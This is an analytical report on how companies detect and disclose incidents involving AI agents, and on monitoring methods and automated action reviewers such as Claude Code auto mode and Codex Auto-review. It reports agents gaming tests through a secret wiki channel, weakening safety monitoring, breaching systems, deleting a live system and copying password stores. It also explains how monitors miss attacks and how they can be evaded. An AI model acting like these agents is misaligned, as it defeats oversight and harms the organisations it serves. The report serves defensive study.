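OpenAI was slow to detect the Hugging Face break-in but quick to disclose it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier case that seems to have gone differently. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. According to independent researchers, the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI, which suggests its staff had found out and intervened.

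OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but didn't say when it had learned of the activity. It is therefore unknown how long the activity went undetected, but OpenAI probably knew about it for at least several weeks before disclosing it.

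Hardly anyone used the wiki, so there was little routine activity to hide the agents' more than 15,000 edits. About half of the agents' accounts also had names that referred to OpenAI. Inside OpenAI's own systems, by contrast, agents could exchange messages amid a lot of legitimate agent traffic.

Less is clear about the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached the portal in June and that the Australian government learned of it in September. These dates don't establish who first noticed the breach, what revealed it, or whether other agent activity had hidden it. The delay could have been mostly in detection or mostly in disclosure, depending on when OpenAI found out.

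The difference matters because a legal deadline for reporting only helps once someone has noticed the incident. Better monitoring makes that more likely, but it doesn't ensure that anyone tells a government.

| Incident | What revealed it | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, as the victim | A combination of security signals | A few days | A few days |
| Hugging Face, at OpenAI | An alert about another intrusion | 9 days | 1 day |
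| Anthropic's first three cases | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Three to four months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth case | Gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months | Weeks |
| German wiki, at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Probably weeks |
| Medicare portal | Not established | Unknown | Unknown, but about three months for both delays together |

### Was familiarity to blame?

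The 27 June decision is the best candidate for a mistake caused by familiarity. Responders investigated an accurate alert, traced it to a test that was supposed to involve hacking, and let the test continue. Security analysts do much the same when they trace an alert to a developer's coding agent and close it.

Judging whether familiarity was the cause would require knowing how many similar alerts the responders had handled before. They may well have become used to such alerts if earlier tests had set off dozens of harmless ones, but if this was the first, they simply misjudged it. OpenAI's report doesn't include that history or explain the decision, though it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

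The other failures have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its research tests closely enough, as Forlini (2026) also concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Anthropic relied on isolation that nobody had properly checked. A company could make either mistake on its first day of using agents, before anyone had time to grow careless.

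Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's responders connected the June alert to a message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about the board in early July. At Hugging Face, the software assembled the right signals but didn't alert the staff on call. By contrast, analysts at the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied hadn't missed any of the known attacks by ignoring a relevant alert. A good alert can still have little effect if nobody with the authority to act receives it or understands its importance.

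The cases are also an imperfect guide to ordinary companies. At Anthropic and in the Hugging Face attack, the models had instructions to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards. A network scan by an office worker's agent should be easier to recognise as strange. But a company that doesn't keep its agents' transcripts couldn't run a search like Anthropic's.

### The incidents nobody noticed

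Incidents become public only if someone notices them and someone discloses them, so the known cases are not a fair sample and probably include too many conspicuous ones. OpenAI's agents crashed a service, flooded a quiet website with edits and took thousands of unsuccessful actions at Hugging Face. An agent that copied one file through its user's account might leave nothing that anyone would investigate.

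The average known delay is also likely to be too short, because it leaves out incidents that haven't been found yet and those that never will be. For example, if an incident from June 2026 takes as long to find as Anthropic's fourth case, it won't come to light until about January 2027.

Anthropic's second search partly corrects for this, because it covered transcripts that nobody had reason to suspect. It also found all four known cases again, but this is only a small test of its hit rate. A search that catches only 47% of cases would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the real hit rate could be around one half. It could be even lower, because earlier searches had already found these four cases, which may make them easier to find than others.

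Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published what happened at Hugging Face. Without that disclosure, Anthropic's own cases might have stayed hidden for longer. When one company keeps an incident quiet, others may therefore take longer to look for the same problem. According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki case, though EU rules may have required a report to the European Commission. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but did not say when.

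OpenAI has also reported that agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, which could keep some incidents out of the record. Counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches millions of transcripts and publishes the results will look worse than one that never searches.

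## Which detection methods work when agents are most of the traffic?

OpenAI's agents were hard to notice partly because many of them shared one set of credentials, and partly because their test gave them an innocent reason to scan networks. A company can prepare for both problems by recording which agent did what and writing down in advance what each agent's task requires. It can also compare each agent's behavior with its past behavior, or plant decoys and watch for agents that touch them. These methods can be compared by what each one assumes, what sets off its false alarms, whether it gets worse as agents multiply, and what it misses.

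### Separate identities and isolated environments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that logs don't attribute the agent's actions to its user, and short-lived credentials that cover only its task. The NCSC published this interim advice on 20 August 2026 and will eventually replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also recommends running agents in sandboxes, which control what a program can reach.

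Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency advises organisations to keep agents' transcripts and the sandbox's access logs and network traffic, and to make the logs unalterable where possible. Security teams should treat agent activity in much the same way as user activity. That makes sense for deciding who receives alerts, but detectors built for people are harder to apply to agents. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people can watch. A fixed schedule also helps detection, because activity at three in the morning becomes suspicious again.

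Isolating agent sessions can make the record of who did what almost exact. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, a closed environment with its own processes, and attached one recorder to each container's first process. Every event in a session's log therefore came from that process or its descendants. To check this, they ran 30 sessions, three at a time, and found that none of the 8,240 events had ended up in the wrong log.

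The method doesn't cover agents that run directly on a shared machine, long-running agents that started before the recorder, or agents built into code editors and desktop applications. Many agents on developers' laptops fall into one of these groups, so a company would have to move those agents into containers to get equally clean records.

A container that accurately records an agent's actions may still let it escape. King and colleagues treat recording and containment as separate problems, and note that capable agents can escape by exploiting configuration mistakes or software flaws. The NCSC gives a similar warning and recommends several layers of isolation, checked regularly to make sure they work. Such checks could catch mistakes like the one at Anthropic, where staff wrongly believed that test machines had no internet connection.

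Separate identities work only if an agent can't use its user's identity. A coding agent that can read the logins saved in its user's browser can act as that user, and the login records will then show the user instead of the agent. False alarms come mostly from agents that nobody has registered. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent not on it. In a company where developers install agents on their own, that policy would at first block a lot of harmless work.

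Adding agents lengthens the registry but doesn't make any one identity less reliable. The main gap is a hijacked agent, which keeps its valid identity. Identity makes the agent's actions easier to trace and its access easier to cut off, but another method has to detect the hijacking. Separate records make detection easier by letting a company score agents against their own baseline. In the earlier threshold example, this could raise the hit rate from 24% to 87%.

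### Names and signatures

An identity is useful only if others can't fake it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that over one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that used the name of a popular consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and returned errors. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk (credential stuffing).

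Cequence, a security vendor, counted about one and a half times as many fake visits at this one marketplace as genuine agent visits across five industries in the same week. If all these visits were pooled, about 60% of those under an agent's name would be fake. That figure exaggerates the problem for a typical website because the fakes came from a single campaign, but one campaign was enough to make the name nearly worthless as evidence.

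The name is easy to fake because it is just a line of text that the visitor's software sends with each request. Exempting any process called Claude on a laptop has the same weakness.

A website can check an agent's cryptographic signature instead of relying on its name. The agent's operator creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a short code from the request and the current time. The website checks the code with the public key. Someone who knows only the agent's name can't compute a valid code, and a code copied from an earlier request won't match a new request.

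For agents inside a company, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own keys and requiring new proof of identity before every privileged action. It warns that attackers can steal keys that are never changed, shared between agents or poorly protected. The attackers' actions then appear in the logs under a trusted agent's name, which delays detection.

The guidance also recommends attestation, in which an agent proves it is running the expected, unmodified code. This should expose a malicious program posing as an agent, and probably tampering with the genuine software. It would not detect an agent hijacked by planted instructions, because these change the text the model reads and leave the code unchanged.

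The NCSC encourages operators whose agents visit other organisations' systems to add identifying information to outgoing messages and to use internet addresses that others can look up. The added information is only a claim of identity unless the operator signs it. An address is harder to fake, but its owner can attach almost any name to it, so a careful website also checks that the name resolves to the same address.

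Signatures can't identify an agent whose operator doesn't want to sign. Pogorelec describes traffic that appeared on a telecom company's websites in September, the day after a major platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 a day. The agent signed in, passed the extra login checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

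A browser update exposed this traffic. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator ran all the browsers. The company judged the activity automated but harmless and let it continue under monitoring. Unlike most detection methods, this one works better as an operator runs more agents. An operator could evade it by spreading the update over two weeks.

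Cequence advises websites to judge visitors by what they do. A visitor that only tries to sign in, and always fails, is abusing the site, whatever it calls itself and however many honest agents also visit. The marketplace attack was crude, though, and a more careful attacker might browse products first. Cequence also recommends reserving extra checks for payments and account changes. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products, so most genuine agents would never meet these checks.

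### A baseline for each agent or task

Once a company's logs separate the agents, the company can record what is normal for each one. The business software company Salesforce does this. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a conference talk given in March, describes the system, which reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading what customers wrote.

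*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a written summary of the talk with the same title, explains how the system works. More than 12,000 agents are active on a typical day, and the system compares each of their sessions with the history of the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. It measures, for example, how many database calls the agent makes, what share of the available data it retrieves, and how rarely agents access the fields it reads. It raises an alert when a session is far enough from normal, and gives more weight to sessions that deviate in several ways.

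The company first had to change its logs, which recorded what happened but not which user or agent was responsible. Without that information, analysts couldn't tell an unusually active user from a compromised agent. Some plausible measurements also failed, and simple counts gave better results. The team built a tool to score the complexity of database queries because it expected data thieves to write complicated ones, but the agents wrote the queries themselves, so the scores mostly reflected how each agent worked.

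According to the summary, monitoring agents produced far fewer false alarms than monitoring users alone, because agents are more constrained and predictable than people, but it gives no figures for this comparison. The headline ratio of prompts to alerts doesn't show whether the alerts were correct, because the speakers advised tuning such a system until it produces the desired number of alerts. A system that picked 30 prompts at random would have the same ratio. Salesforce was still working out how many past alerts had been correct, and the summary doesn't report a hit rate.

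Others think people behave more regularly than agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* describes employees as working predictable hours and using the same applications from familiar places. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that an agent can respond differently to identical prompts because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text, or changes in its environment. In *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) expect agents to be more predictable than people in some respects but also capable of more sophisticated evasion. They add that legitimate adaptation is hard to distinguish from compromise.

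Much of this disagreement comes from having different kinds of agents in mind. Salesforce's customers build agents for particular jobs, and each active agent handles about 150 prompts a day on average, so it soon builds up a useful history. A general coding agent changes tasks so often that a baseline built from all of them would look erratic, even if the agent handled each task consistently.

For general agents, a company can instead keep a baseline for each kind of task. It then has to sort sessions by task reliably, and each baseline is built from fewer sessions. The evidence for this approach is weak so far, since task baselines removed only a few false alarms in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

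King and colleagues provide better measurements of how much agents' traces reveal. They trained several detectors on agent sessions and tested them on families of attack not in the training data. The best, a small language model given only records of requests to the operating system, reached an AUROC of 0.922. The default rules of Falco, a free security tool widely used on Linux servers, reached 0.572, barely better than chance. Those rules flag behaviour that is suspicious on a server, but agents do many of the same things in ordinary work.

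These results are encouraging for detection but only partly support baselines, because the trained detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless sessions. Even a score of 0.922 is too low at a large scale. Assuming the bell curves from the threshold example, a detector with that score would catch about 4% of harmful sessions at a million sessions a day.

The most useful records depended on the attack. When a tampered tool copied secrets into a log file, detectors that used operating-system records averaged 0.976, while those that used the agent's transcript and tool descriptions averaged 0.586, because the theft never appeared in the transcript. For attacks that planted misleading references in documents the agent retrieved, transcript-based detectors did better, averaging 0.906 compared with 0.703 for those that used operating-system records. These averages come from easier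 tests, in which the detectors had already seen the same kinds of attack, but they still suggest that a company with only one kind of record will be barely able to detect some attacks.

Baselines can also depend on incidental details of an agent's software. King and colleagues tried their detectors on a second agent with a different model and harness. Three of the four designs still scored between 0.84 and 0.998, but one fell to 0.662, with a wide margin of error. They traced the failure to a count of file paths in the temporary folder. Claude Code wrote files there in every session, while the second agent left the folder untouched in 57% of its sessions. A company could easily make the same mistake by recording a measurement that reflects the harness rather than the work.

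New agents predictably cause false alarms. Salesforce expects alerts to be noisy for about 14 days while the system learns each agent's normal behavior, and warns that analysts who receive these alerts without explanation may lose trust in the system. If a model update required another 14 days of learning, and the provider released an update every two months, each agent would spend nearly a quarter of its time in this noisy period.

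More agents make the method worse, as in the threshold example. Baselines also miss harm that resembles the agent's usual work. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends baselines, but warns that detectors tuned to normal behaviour may miss an attacker using a trusted agent's identity. Even a correct alert may come late. At the time of the talk, Salesforce's system took 12 to 24 hours to raise an alert, and by then a hijacked agent could have copied a lot of data.

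### Limits declared in advance

A baseline records what agents usually do, but a company often knows before an agent starts which data, tools and destinations its task requires. It can list these as permitted and flag anything else. Turner reports that the NCSC advises organisations to document what is inside and outside an agent's scope, including any "red lines", before deploying it.

Suppose a company uses an agent to find customers who were billed twice in October. The company lets the agent read October's billing records, run database queries and save a report in one folder. The agent can connect only to the database, that folder and its model provider.

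| What the agent does | Within the limits? | What it might mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads October's billing records | Yes | Ordinary work |
| Requests administrator rights | No | A hijacking, an overreaching agent or a misconfigured database |
| Opens the contracts table to check a discount | No | Useful work that nobody anticipated |
| Copies every October record into the report | Yes | Careless work or the first step of a theft |

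A rule that compares an agent's requests with its task raises an alert when the agent asks for administrator rights the task doesn't need, even if hundreds of other agents made the same request that morning. A baseline trained on those agents' activity would treat the request as normal.

The alert doesn't show why the agent made the request, but the company can refuse it automatically and investigate later. This is an advantage over an anomaly score, which is rarely reliable enough to justify blocking anything. An agent that reads billing records doesn't need administrator rights, so refusing them doesn't interrupt its work. If hundreds of agents make the same request, the most likely cause is a fault in their setup, and one investigation may cover them all.

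Declared limits differ from account permissions, which tend to cover everything the owner might ever need. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad access to files, so it does both. Its permissions allowed it to delete the logs, but a limit based on the task would have blocked the deletion because it had nothing to do with installing an update.

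The company also has to check the limits at every request. In another of the guidance's examples, the system checks a customer-support agent's permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling software can then use the agent to change customers' accounts. Checking each request against a central policy closes this gap, provided the policy is current.

According to *Signals in the Noise*, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. A limit against deleting live systems during a bug fix would have stopped this, regardless of how often agents rebuild things elsewhere.

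The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* also favoured comparing actions with the task, and considered doing far more than the task requires one of the most useful signs that an AI system is out of control. The paper rates continuous activity at an inhuman pace low, because others can easily imitate it. These judgements come from 14 interviews, not tests, and ordinary agents exceed their tasks too. But an agent that does so is worth stopping even if nobody has hijacked it, so such alerts are less often a waste of time.

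Limits on destinations are the easiest to write and among the most valuable. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes the NCSC's four levels of network access:

| Level | What the agent can reach |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The whole internet |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations |
| 3 | Only the service that runs its model |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which also contains the model |

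Heaton points out that an agent with read-only access can still leak data. An attacker can plant an instruction to put private information into the address of the next web page the agent visits. Restricting the agent to a list of approved services prevents this unless the attacker can receive data through one of them. OpenAI's agents exploited a similar loophole when they turned an approved service into a message board.

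False alarms come from limits that are too narrow, like the one that blocked the contracts table, and they increase with the number of tasks. If the limits are wrong for one task in 1,000, a company with 10,000 tasks a day gets ten false alarms, and one with a million gets 1,000. The method's hit rate stays the same, but the company needs more people to sort out the refusals, or agents have to work around them. The company may then be tempted to widen the limits each time an agent reports being blocked, and permissions could accumulate just as exclusions do in SigmaHQ's rules.

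Good limits are also hard to write for an agent that receives a vague request such as "find out why sales fell", though fairly easy for one that does the same job every night. Users may not supply the missing limits, judging by how little the standing rules in Yan's experiment helped. For open-ended work, a person or a system has to judge each action against the request, which is the purpose of model-based review.

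The method misses harm done within the limits. An agent whose job is to approve payments can approve a fraudulent one without exceeding its task. Limits on quantity can reduce this harm. If fewer than 200 customers normally have a billing error, the company could cap the report at 1,000 records, which would stop the agent from copying all the customer records at once, though a patient attacker could still take 1,000 a day.

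### Decoys

Decoys are files, accounts or credentials with no legitimate use. A company might create an account that has no access to anything, save its password in a configuration file, and have the login system raise an alert whenever someone tries to use the account. This needs no baseline because the normal number of attempts is zero.

The Australian Signals Directorate's list of recommended controls doesn't include decoys, but decoys are in some ways well suited to networks where agents are most of the traffic. Contact with a decoy stands out from ordinary agent activity unless agents also touch decoys in their normal work, which depends on how widely they search.

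Agents sometimes search very widely. One agent in Fishbein's data copied a whole password store to get one token, and it would have copied any decoy password in it. An alert would have been useful even without an attacker, because it would have revealed a real exposure. But if Claude Code just lists the logins saved in Windows, as in one of Sophos's cases, an alert about a decoy among them might only annoy an analyst.

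The company can reduce such alerts by sending them only when a session tries the decoy password, rather than whenever one reads the file containing it. Suppose agents run 100,000 sessions a day and one in 1,000 happens to read the file. Alerting on every reading would produce 100 alerts a day. If one in 200 of those sessions then tries the password, alerting on use would produce about one alert every two days. The company could still log the readings and look at them if something else went wrong.

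If an alert is raised only when someone uses the decoy password, an intruder who only reads the file goes unnoticed. If the intruder also copies real passwords and tries those first, the alert may come too late. Raising an alert on reading is probably better for files that no task should lead an agent to, such as those in another department's archive. A decoy in a code folder that an agent is supposed to search is a poor choice, because a thorough agent will open it.

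Decoys are more likely to catch intruders who search widely. Suppose a machine stores 20 passwords, of which two are decoys. An intruder who tries one at random has a 10% chance of hitting a decoy, one who tries three has a 28% chance, and one who tries all 20 is certain to hit one. An intruder who already knows which account to use will probably never touch a decoy. Neither will a hijacked agent that copies its user's own code, since it can do that without searching.

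Decoys are therefore better at catching exploration than misuse of familiar access. Well-placed decoys might have caught some of the snooping employees whom Facade missed in Google's test, or OpenAI's agents as they explored Hugging Face's systems.

Isolation and decoys work well together. If each agent's container holds a different decoy password, any attempt to use one reveals which container the password came from, even if the attempt is made weeks later from another country. This would help when agents share an account and can't be distinguished in the login records.

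Language models make decoys harder to use. An agent may treat a decoy document as genuine and repeat its contents, so a false price list could end up in a letter to a customer. A decoy password is safer because it contains no information to repeat. An agent might also recognise a decoy, particularly if its instructions tell it which files to avoid. Such instructions would reduce innocent contact with decoys, but a hijacked agent would also know which files to avoid.

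The number of agents affects decoys less than it affects baselines. It doesn't change an intruder's chance of touching a decoy, but innocent contacts grow with the number of sessions, so a decoy that works well in a small trial may later produce too many false alarms. Decoys have the advantage only if harmless agents rarely touch them, and that rate depends on each company's agents and on where it puts the decoys. A company can measure this rate fairly easily by planting a few decoys and recording contacts for several weeks before sending alerts to analysts.

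### Choosing between the methods

Separate identities are the natural first step, because the other methods work better when a company knows which agent acted. For agents with well-defined jobs, declared limits look more promising than baselines, because limits can block an action immediately and work just as well when the action becomes common. Baselines are more useful for detecting harm that stays within the limits, and decoys for detecting intruders who are still looking around. None of the four methods works well against a hijacked general-purpose agent that misuses data it normally handles.

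| Method | What it assumes | What causes false alarms | Effect of more agents | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate, signed identities and isolation | Agents can't use their users' credentials or escape | Unregistered agents and expired keys | More upkeep, but no loss of accuracy | Hijacked agents that keep a valid identity |
| A baseline for each agent or task | Harmless work is regular and harmful work looks different | New agents, unfamiliar tasks and model updates | More false alarms, or a higher threshold and more missed attacks | Gradual changes and harm that resembles usual work |
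| Declared limits | Someone can specify what the task needs | Limits that are too narrow or out of date | The same hit rate, but more refusals to sort out | Harm within the limits |
| Decoys | Honest users have no reason to touch them, and intruders don't recognise them | Agents and other software that search widely | The same hit rate, but more innocent contacts | Intruders who go straight to real data |

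## Can automated reviewers replace tired people?

A hijacked agent can stay within its limits while misusing data it normally handles, so someone still has to judge whether each action serves the user's request. People do this poorly after dozens of permission prompts. AI companies now give much of this work to a second language model, which reviews an action before the agent carries it out.

### Rules, a filter and a second look

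Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how such a reviewer works. Fixed rules first allow actions that Anthropic considers safe, such as reading a file or searching code. Shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do more damage go to a classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block them.

The classifier first runs a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. The agent goes ahead with any action the filter allows. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict is final.

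The default instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including destroying data, sending it to outsiders and switching off logs. Anything the agent chose on its own also counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code) therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. That is a real risk. Another Anthropic monitor would have missed the PyPI case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Leaving out the results protects the classifier from instructions planted in them, and a separate program scans the results and warns the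 agent about anything suspicious. But with these omissions, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a detail. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one, the classifier may be unable to determine whose job it is.

### Error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude attempted something dangerous. It also generated 1,000 attempts to leak data.

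| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning step | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step can only release actions that the filter has stopped, so it can't reduce misses. But it does make the reviewer better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. On the bell curves used earlier for human watchers, the filter's results correspond to a sensitivity of about 2.9. If Anthropic had just relaxed the filter until it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the filter would have missed about 41% of the dangerous ones. With the reasoning step, sensitivity rises to about 3.6 and the miss rate is 17%.

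The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents about nine cases out of 52, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 30%. The true figure could be higher, since Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on the same cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

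### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer catches about eight of the ten and blocks about 4,000 harmless actions, so roughly one block in 480 is justified. The fast filter alone would catch nine and block 85,000 harmless actions.

A security operations centre couldn't work with that ratio. If each investigation took ten minutes, 4,000 of them would occupy more than 80 analysts for a full working day. In auto mode, though, people don't investigate most blocks. The agent receives a reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way. It usually finds one, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

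Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 actions, so the 20-block limit should mostly interrupt very long runs. Stopping is also a safeguard, because each retry gives a persistent agent another chance to get past the classifier. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a model that blocks one attempt is likely to block a similar one.

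OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. It needs fewer reviews because the agent works in a sandbox, and a second model reviews only actions that would reach outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. With manual approval, users would have been prompted about the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

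The OpenAI reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The 99.1% figure is limited evidence of accuracy, because users approve some requests they shouldn't.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic has strengthened its classifier since March with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that also sells a monitoring product. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

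Apollo then tested the classifier again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Anthropic reported in August that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the changes evidently helped against more than the attacks Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted.

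A second test provides only weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to plant malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded with auto mode off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent.

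The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. In OpenAI's own synthetic test, an earlier version of the reviewer had caught 99.3% of the main kinds of planted-instruction attack. Anthropic funded the test with the less favorable result, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, but the gap between the two tests is a good reason to distrust any single miss rate.

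### Why one test found 81% missed

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of auto mode. In April, they gave a Claude agent 128 requests with a clear purpose but an ambiguous scope. For example, the user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a computer cluster where other people's jobs had very similar names. For each request, a fixed policy defined which targets the agent could touch. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 affected a target outside the policy. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

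Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% arises because the researchers counted actions that the fixed rules had passed without sending them to the classifier. These made up 51 of the 115 misses. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the actions it did judge, so the fixed rules explain only a small part of the gap. One of the four kinds of task accounted for 78 of the misses, but the overall miss rate would still be 64% without it.

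The choice of cases matters more. Each of Anthropic's 52 cases had seemed dangerous to someone. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and counted every action on a forbidden one, even when little was at stake. Telling such targets apart often requires knowing who owns them, and the classifier doesn't receive the command results that would show this. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates aren't comparable and that theirs shouldn't be extrapolated to ordinary use.

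| Test of auto mode | Cases | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that someone had noticed | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 unauthorised actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Anthropic, with paid testers, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, after the changes | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 7% |

In the stress test, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it judged and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. It blocked commands more often when they affected a live production system, whether or not the user had authorised them, so it was apparently responding to how risky a command looked. The 31.9% figure overstates the false alarm rate because the agent often retried a blocked command in smaller pieces, and each piece counted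 again.

Auto mode also made little difference to how often the agent finished a task safely. The agent did so for 42 of the 128 requests with auto mode, and for 38 when Ji and colleagues turned the checks off. They ran each request only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Dependence on what the user said

The stress test and Anthropic's own analysis of its misses both suggest that these models are better at recognising that an action is dangerous than at recognising whether the user has permitted it. Deleting a folder may be routine or disastrous depending on what the user wanted, and the reviewer can infer that only from the user's words.

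*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this ability directly by presenting safety models with 40 scenarios, each under four different authorisations. In a further test on linked pairs of cases, three models judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs. Some models can evidently do this well, at least when the authorisation is written down.

A reviewer that respects the user's wishes also depends on the user being honest. *Ajar* (2026), a study of several defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction came in the user's own input. Auto mode should largely behave this way, because people need to direct their agents, but the reviewer therefore offers little protection against a malicious employee or someone using a stolen account. Anthropic has since described a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the company,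 that it designed auto mode's classifier never to approve. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A similar difficulty arises when one agent delegates a task to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does to carry it out can look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the second agent returns its results, in case planted instructions hijacked that agent during the task.

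Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists user authorisation among the main unsolved design questions for such monitors. Asking the user more often would settle many doubtful cases, but it would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove, especially in tasks that run for hours or days.

### Do models tire?

In Anthropic's comparison with paid testers, the classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. A model that judges each action in a separate call has no memory of the thousands of harmless actions it approved in other sessions, so it has no obvious equivalent of the prevalence effect. But its developers can produce a similar result by raising the cutoff to avoid annoying users. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower hit rate when it trained an automatic code reviewer, because people bypass slow or noisy tools. This tradeoff is deliberate, unlike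 an analyst's drift towards dismissing alerts, and a company can measure and reverse it.

An automated monitor can still misjudge long sessions even when it reads the whole record. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors of an agent that made bank transfers, some to the wrong person or for a forbidden purpose. They lengthened the records with harmless searches and asked each monitor to rate its suspicion from 1 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the average gap in ratings between harmful and harmless sessions shrank almost to zero in records of more than 50,000 tokens (word fragments). The monitors often became suspicious of harmless sessions, whereas a bored person tends to become less suspicious.

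It helped to have one model list the relevant facts without judging them and another judge only the list. This restored a gap of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. However, the researchers gave the first model separate instructions for each of the four kinds, specifying what sort of fact to look for. A company facing a new kind of misconduct wouldn't have such instructions. The weakest model also gained little on the harder cases.

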